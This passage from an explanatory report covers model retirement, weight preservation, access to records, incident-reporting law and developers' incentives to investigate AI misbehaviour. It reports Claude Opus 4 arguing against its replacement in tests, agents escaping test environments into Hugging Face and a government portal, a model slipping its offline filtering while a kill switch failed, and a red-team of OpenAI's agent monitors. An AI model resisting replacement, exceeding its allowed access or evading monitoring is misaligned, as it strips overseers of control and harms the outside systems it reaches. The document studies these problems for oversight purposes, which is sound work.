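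Chen and his colleagues revised the study in August 2023, adding 500 composite numbers to the test. The gap between the two versions shrank but remained, with the March version getting 84 percent right and the June version 51 percent. The critics had found the March version as bad as the June one, probably because their test left out composites with small factors. Chen's team included those, and a model can spot many of them from the last digit. Both sides agreed that the versions also responded differently when told to work step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote four, usually just a yes or no.

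The comparison was possible because OpenAI had kept both versions under fixed names. It shut down the March version in March 2026 and scheduled the June version's shutdown for October. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' answers, so anyone can still score the answers differently. But outsiders can't ask either model a new question.

### Changes behind a fixed name

A provider may keep a model's name the same but change the chips, the software, the precision of the arithmetic or a hidden system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of the Grok chatbot on the social network X. Grok's maker, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

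Watching for such changes has been expensive for outsiders. One project that ran standard tests on five models every day stopped after 40 days because of the cost, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper check. They send a model the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compare averages from two periods. They then shuffle the replies between the periods to see how often chance alone would produce as large a difference. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking one model hourly for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

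The researchers used the method to watch 189 hosted models from ten providers for more than four months. At the six providers where changes were most frequent, they found 36 likely changes, a little over one per model per year. Most involved open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A host can evidently change how such a model behaves while the published file stays the same. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and it works only when the provider reveals the probabilities. These were available for only 23 percent of the models the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers.

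### Typical lifetimes

The lifetimes below come from the three companies' official notices, including OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Each lifetime starts on the date in the model's name, or on its release date if the name has no date.

| Model | Start | End of access | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 |
| GPT-4o, first version | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 |
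| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 (redirected) | 17 |
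| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 (redirected) | 2 |

Anthropic has retired eleven models with dates in their names. Their median lifetime was 427 days (14 months), with a range of 12 to 25 months. OpenAI's main models have lasted longer, but their lifetimes are getting shorter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon will have been available for about nine weeks when redirection starts on 15 December 2026.

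OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down its main models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns require it to act faster. It may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after the shutdown. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and some cloud companies that offer Claude set their own dates. Google gave four weeks' notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its release notes contain no warning about Gemini 3.7 Flash before the day Google announced the redirection of requests for that model. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle*, a 2025 page for business customers, listed a retirement date for Gemini 2.0 Flash exactly one year after its release.

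A customer's fine-tuned model stops working when its base model is retired. The copies of GPT-4o that Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned to study emergent misalignment will therefore stop working by 14 January 2027. OpenAI's service closes to new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January, so researchers won't be able to make replacements there after that date.

A developer can't retire an open-weight model in this way, but many people use such models through a hosting company, which can stop offering them. If the model has 12 billion weights, users can still run it on a good home computer, but few universities could run one with 675 billion.

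### Research on models that have gone

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,242 biomedical papers that named a particular language model in the abstract. Some papers were paired with more than one model, giving 8,931 paper-model pairs. In 42 percent of these pairs, the model had already been retired when the paper appeared or was due to be retired within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after its retirement. Only 12 percent of the pairs involved open-weight models.

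The 42 percent figure is already out of date. The researchers checked retirement dates in July 2026, when GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had none. In October, OpenAI announced that both would shut down in January 2027. Adding every pairing with those two models would raise the share to 58 percent. The true figure is probably between 42 and 58 percent, because some of the papers appeared more than two years before the shutdown. Wolfrath and colleagues also used a dated snapshot of GPT-4o to extract the model names from the abstracts, so nobody will be able to repeat that step with the same model after January.

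A paper can still be right after its model is withdrawn, but odd results become harder to explain. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested whether open-weight models on one hosting service would give the same answer when asked several times to describe the structure of a prompt. An early draft concluded that models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, couldn't do the task at all. Sarkar later noticed that the study's software timed out after 60 seconds, though many reasoning models need longer to answer. This was the most likely explanation for the result, but the host had withdrawn the models, so Sarkar couldn't confirm it and retracted the conclusion.

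By 17 August 2026, about ten weeks after the measurements, the host had dropped ten of the 15 models named in the study. Researchers could still download most of them and run them elsewhere, but doing so would not reveal a fault in the hosting service. The study remained useful because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, enough to redo most of the analysis.

### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Some users had become attached to the model, which still had a reputation for flattery after the rollback of April 2025. OpenAI (2026) said that subscribers had wanted more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It also said that their feedback had shaped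 the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. If that is a share of all users, it understates demand, because only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o. Business customers kept the model in their customised chatbots until 3 April. People's old conversations remained, but new replies in them come from a newer model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

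OpenAI kept GPT-4o in its API, so researchers could still query it after ChatGPT's users had lost it. But the three dated versions of the standard model are all from 2024, so they can't include the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users. Outsiders who want to examine the version behind that incident have no fixed name to request. Another name, chatgpt-4o-latest, pointed to whichever version of the model ChatGPT was using, but OpenAI shut it down on 17 February 2026.

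### Why storing a model is cheaper than serving it

Anthropic has made the most detailed public promise about old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of any model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. When it retires a model, it will interview the model about its development and use, record any preferences the model expresses about future models, and keep a report with the weights. It does not promise to act on those preferences.

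Anthropic gives four reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. More speculatively, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The fourth reason is safety. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and it sometimes misbehaved when it had no acceptable way to prevent this. Nobody had designed it to protect itself, so this was a kind of emergent agency. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement practices will make such behavior less likely.

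The company says it still retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. But to answer promptly, it has to be in the memory of AI chips, and it would need at least 15 chips with 141 gigabytes each. Five old models would need five such sets, even when hardly anyone was using them. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that staff also have to keep each model working as the software around it changes. A developer could save money by loading an old model only on request, if users were willing to wait.

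Anthropic's promise covers a model's weights and its retirement report. It doesn't mention the prompts, filters and tools used with the model, so Anthropic could keep the promise and still be unable to reconstruct an old product. Mowshowitz would also like a plan for handing the weights to someone else if the company fails.

The interviews are weaker evidence than the weights. Claude Sonnet 3.6, the first model to be interviewed, was mostly neutral about its retirement, but users who knew it well said it talked quite differently to them. The programmer Simon Willison dismissed the idea that such a model has morally relevant preferences, though he strongly supports keeping weights. Anyone who doubts an interview can repeat it differently as long as the model still runs.

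### Claude Opus 3 after retirement

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API. The model's interview answers included a request for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections", and Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff read each essay before posting it but don't edit it.

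Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no such promise for other models. It says the company started with Opus 3 because users loved it and researchers found it interesting. If models stay available because they are popular, the ones most useful for studying misbehaviour may be retired, since a model that alarmed people could be more informative than one they enjoyed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic audited with model diffing before release, left the company's own platforms on 30 November 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which attacked the real software project, will stay until at least June 2027.

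### Whether to keep a dangerous model

Haggstrom argues in *On model weight preservation* that Anthropic should not have promised to keep every model, because a developer should be free to destroy a dangerous one. In his example, a company discovers some months after release that a model can help to build biological weapons or improve itself. Thieves might steal the stored weights, or an AI might copy them out, so he thinks the company ought to delete them if the danger is severe enough. He also rejects the safety argument for preservation, because he thinks nobody should deploy an AI that people have to avoid provoking.

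That is a serious objection to a promise without exceptions. But a dangerous model is also the one investigators would most want to examine, and deleting it would leave them with transcripts but no way to test an explanation. One of his readers suggested keeping the weights offline in a secure facility for a fixed period of study, then deleting them. This would reduce the risk of theft, though investigators might not find the cause before the deadline.

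## Who can read the records, and who has reason to act on them?

A developer that keeps a dangerous model offline for study also decides who may study it. Most other evidence about AI systems is also privately held, and it may be split among several companies.

### Who holds which records

Suppose an accounting firm's AI agent starts splitting large payments into small ones so that none of them needs a manager's approval. The firm has the agent's instructions and the bank statements. The model's developer has the checkpoints, which might show whether the model learned during training to avoid approvals. If the firm rents the model through a cloud company, the developer may never have seen the firm's requests.

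| Holder | What it usually has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, checkpoints, training transcripts, conversations on its own service | What customers' software did with the answers |
| Cloud host | Records of traffic and computing use, sometimes the requests themselves | Anything about how the model was trained |
| Business customer | Its own prompts and tools, and the consequences | The weights, and the provider's unannounced changes |
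| Regulator | Reports that companies send it, and whatever it has the power to demand | Most other records |
| Outside researcher | Published weights and the answers a model gives to its questions | Nearly everything else, unless a company invites the researcher in |

Many business customers have less than this. Amazon Web Services (2026) lists records that its customers lack when they investigate an AI incident, including logs of prompts and answers, the history of model versions, and traces of agents' decisions. It warns them that "if not collected before the incident, it does not exist." Amazon sells logging and storage, so it stands to gain from this advice, but the advice is sound.

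Skilled investigators can also lack the records they need. AISI, for example, had no training records against which to check its explanation of Mythos 5's attack.

### What invited outsiders may see

Outside researchers usually get the best access by invitation. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and interviewed about a dozen staff. They sent OpenAI a 61-page report.

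The researchers had to work on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and have an escort on site (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). OpenAI removed details of one flaw from the public account. It told the researchers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they have not checked this.

There are legitimate reasons for these restrictions. A rival would pay a great deal for OpenAI's code, and a published description of a flaw could help an attacker, or a future model trained on it, to exploit the flaw. But a company could give the same reasons for withholding something merely embarrassing, and the public couldn't tell the difference. Company accounts raise a similar problem, and the usual solution is for an auditor to examine the confidential material and publish only a conclusion. This works if the auditor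 can insist on seeing more than the company first provides.

METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill for access to data when it investigated a more serious case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. METR's investigation was to last two days on OpenAI's premises. The first data proved too limited, and OpenAI invited METR back twice to examine more, which gave it greater access than originally planned.

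### The 2025 order to keep deleted chats

Users' privacy is a stronger reason to limit access, and sometimes to keep no record. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and many delete the conversation afterwards. OpenAI normally erases deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days.

On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. *The New York Times* and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that deleted chats might contain evidence of users obtaining their articles through ChatGPT. The order covered most consumer accounts but excluded ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers and businesses whose contracts ruled out storage. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The duty to keep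 new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

Both sides had a point. Once OpenAI had erased a chat, no court could examine it, but keeping everyone's chats exposed millions of people to leaks and legal demands to preserve evidence that might be in only a few chats. Investigators of emergent agency face the same choice. Anthropic found one of the break-ins by its models in a transcript about seven months old. If the only evidence had been in a conversation that a customer had deleted, a 30-day rule would have erased it long before anyone looked.

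A developer could reduce the conflict by removing names and keeping only suspicious conversations for longer. But removing names doesn't always hide who is speaking, and a filter for suspicious conversations will miss a behaviour that nobody has thought of. Privacy is a much weaker objection to keeping transcripts of training runs and internal tests, where most of the text comes from models. Those transcripts can still contain outsiders' details if an agent has reached a real system, but far fewer people need protection.

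### What the law requires

Four laws show how differently legislators have approached these records.

| Law | Applies from | Logs of what the system did | Incident reports | Published safety plan | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes, for at least six months | Yes, for serious incidents | No | Authorities can demand logs and documents |
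| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | No | Yes, normally within 15 days | Yes | No regular audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes | No annual audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | No | Yes | Yes | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

The European rules apply to AI systems with high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. These systems must record events automatically, and both the provider and the business using the system must keep the logs they control. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products, but an amendment postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also rather short, since a firm that kept them no longer than that would have deleted a transcript like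 the one Anthropic found.

The three American laws apply to the largest developers of advanced models, whatever their customers use the models for. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Its audit requirement is the first of its kind in an American state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit can show whether a company follows its own plan, but a company that never promised to keep its training transcripts could pass the audit without keeping them.

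The plans leave developers a lot of discretion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI describes its practices that go beyond the law in a separate document, which it can rewrite when it likes.

None of the four laws requires a developer to keep checkpoints, so even investigators with full logs may have no old version of the model to test. The nearest American equivalent to such a requirement is the general duty to preserve relevant evidence once a lawsuit is likely. By then, to save space, a developer may have legally deleted the checkpoints from the weeks when the behaviour arose.

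### Incidents below the threshold

Whether an event must be reported also depends on how the law defines an incident. California's definition mostly concerns death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recounts that state officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but European rules don't require an independent outside investigation. GovAI adds that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that agents had broken into and the AI firms' own disclosures.

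A high reporting threshold spares officials from reading about every failed test. It also excludes much of the evidence that would help diagnose emergent agency early, because an agent may pursue an unplanned goal many times before it injures anyone.

Three US agencies set a much lower threshold in October 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers any case in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's rules or safeguards, whether or not an outsider is harmed. It also covers near misses. Its ten practices include collecting and keeping evidence, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. These practices come close to describing what an investigator would need, but they are voluntary.

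The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it has put a defence official in charge of designing a process, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The demand followed an incident at Anthropic. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

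### Why a company might not investigate

Suppose a developer earns $90 million a month from an assistant and learns that it sometimes hides its mistakes from users. Finding the cause would take the company's best engineers six weeks, but they are working on its next model, which is due in eight weeks. Withdrawing the assistant while they investigate would cost about $125 million, even if every customer came back. The company could instead add a line to the prompt telling the assistant to admit its mistakes, and hope that the next model does better.

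That hope may be misplaced, because the company pays for an investigation now, while the benefits come later and go partly to others. Users avoid harm, and rivals can read the findings for free if the company publishes them. The company also benefits from finding a cause early. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the goblin habit because its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

Commercial pressure can also determine how a company interprets its evidence. For example, users' approval of the flattering GPT-4o outweighed the testers' doubts. An investigation can create legal risk too, because a memo describing a fault may serve in court as proof that the company knew about it.

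Competition makes all this worse. When OpenAI announced a pause in August 2026, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its models less than three weeks earlier. A joint slowdown would remove the fear of falling behind, but companies that agree to hold back their products can breach competition law. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for slower development, and their calls have already helped to bring about an antitrust lawsuit.

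### OpenAI stops its training runs

At least one company has accepted these costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's August pause, which followed the Hugging Face breach and early signs that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

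OpenAI also extended its monitoring. When the METR and Redwood researchers arrived in July, the system they tested did not cover reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI says it had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest. By August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model could use tools.

Under the new arrangement, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If they find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system alerts the research, safety and security teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This helps to counter the commercial pressure, because the teams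 have a reason to stop an expensive run while they are still uncertain, whereas usually someone has to prove that a problem is real first.

Monitoring an activity takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity itself. A developer that spent $500 million on computing for the activity would spend another $100 million on monitoring it, a substantial cost to accept if no law requires it.

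A month later, on 20 September 2026, a research model working on a research question found a gap in the filtering that was supposed to keep it offline, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had the record, and someone had seen the alert in time to act, but the automatic shutdown didn't work and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

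OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Frontier training now runs without internet access. OpenAI can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). That is much faster than two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic rule gives the order.

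The pauses show that a leading developer will give up research time after a serious scare. They are weaker evidence about what it would do with a profitable product, because OpenAI stopped work on models in development while customers kept using the released ones. The pauses also dealt more with containing models than with explaining their behaviour. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model in the September incident and planned a new run with better alignment training. This may well have been wise, but it tries to correct the problem without fully diagnosing it. Investigators would still want the abandoned model's checkpoints, to find out whether the new run is likely to produce the same behaviour.

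### When good records pay

Companies have selfish reasons to keep records too. A training run that crashes without a recent checkpoint wastes computing time, and engineers can't repair a product if they don't know what changed. Banks and hospitals that buy AI have to answer to their own regulators, so they may refuse a product that doesn't record what it does. A supplier that can show what its agent did can defend itself better if a customer blames it for a loss.

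Liability can encourage or discourage logging, because logs can prove that a company took care or that it ignored a warning. American courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence it had a duty to preserve, but they are much less likely to penalise it for never creating the record. Unless a law or a contract requires logging, a cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to log less.

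Companies can make money from only some of the records that would explain an emergent goal. A billing dispute needs a list of what the agent did last month. Neither billing disputes nor crash recovery gives a company much reason to keep 80 old checkpoints or the candidate models it rejected. The Amazon slides suggest that many customers haven't yet demanded even the simpler records.

Reputation gives developers a further reason to investigate, and OpenAI has begun to publish what it finds. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published in September 2026 with six reports on cases from the previous six months, sets out a voluntary process for investigating and disclosing misbehaviour. Publishing unflattering cases is to OpenAI's credit, but a company that chooses which cases to report can leave out the worst. It can also inform those affected later than they would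 like. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal, but the authorities heard about it only in September. Late detection could explain this delay as easily as reluctance to disclose.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, of the kind engineers prepare for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI's guidelines include investigations of misalignment incidents. If the company followed them, an unexplained incident would delay the next run, and the people who most wanted that run would have a reason to fund the investigation. The effect would depend on who judged the argument, and a manager with a launch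 date to meet would be a poor choice.

### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders may soon have less evidence to work with. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside both companies. It reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be made public safely, and that some want the companies to keep future ones for internal use. Some employees also fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety.

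These sources are anonymous, and staff who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and noted that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is plainly right, since several of the year's worst incidents involved models that had only been used internally.

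Keeping a model internal would protect the public from some harms, but it would also leave fewer people to notice its faults. Users' complaints prompted OpenAI to look into ChatGPT's verbal habits, and outside researchers can test a released model without asking permission. Almost no one but the developer's staff would see how an internal model behaves. California's law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of such risks from internal use. The developers write those summaries themselves, so officials who doubted one would need access to the transcripts behind it.
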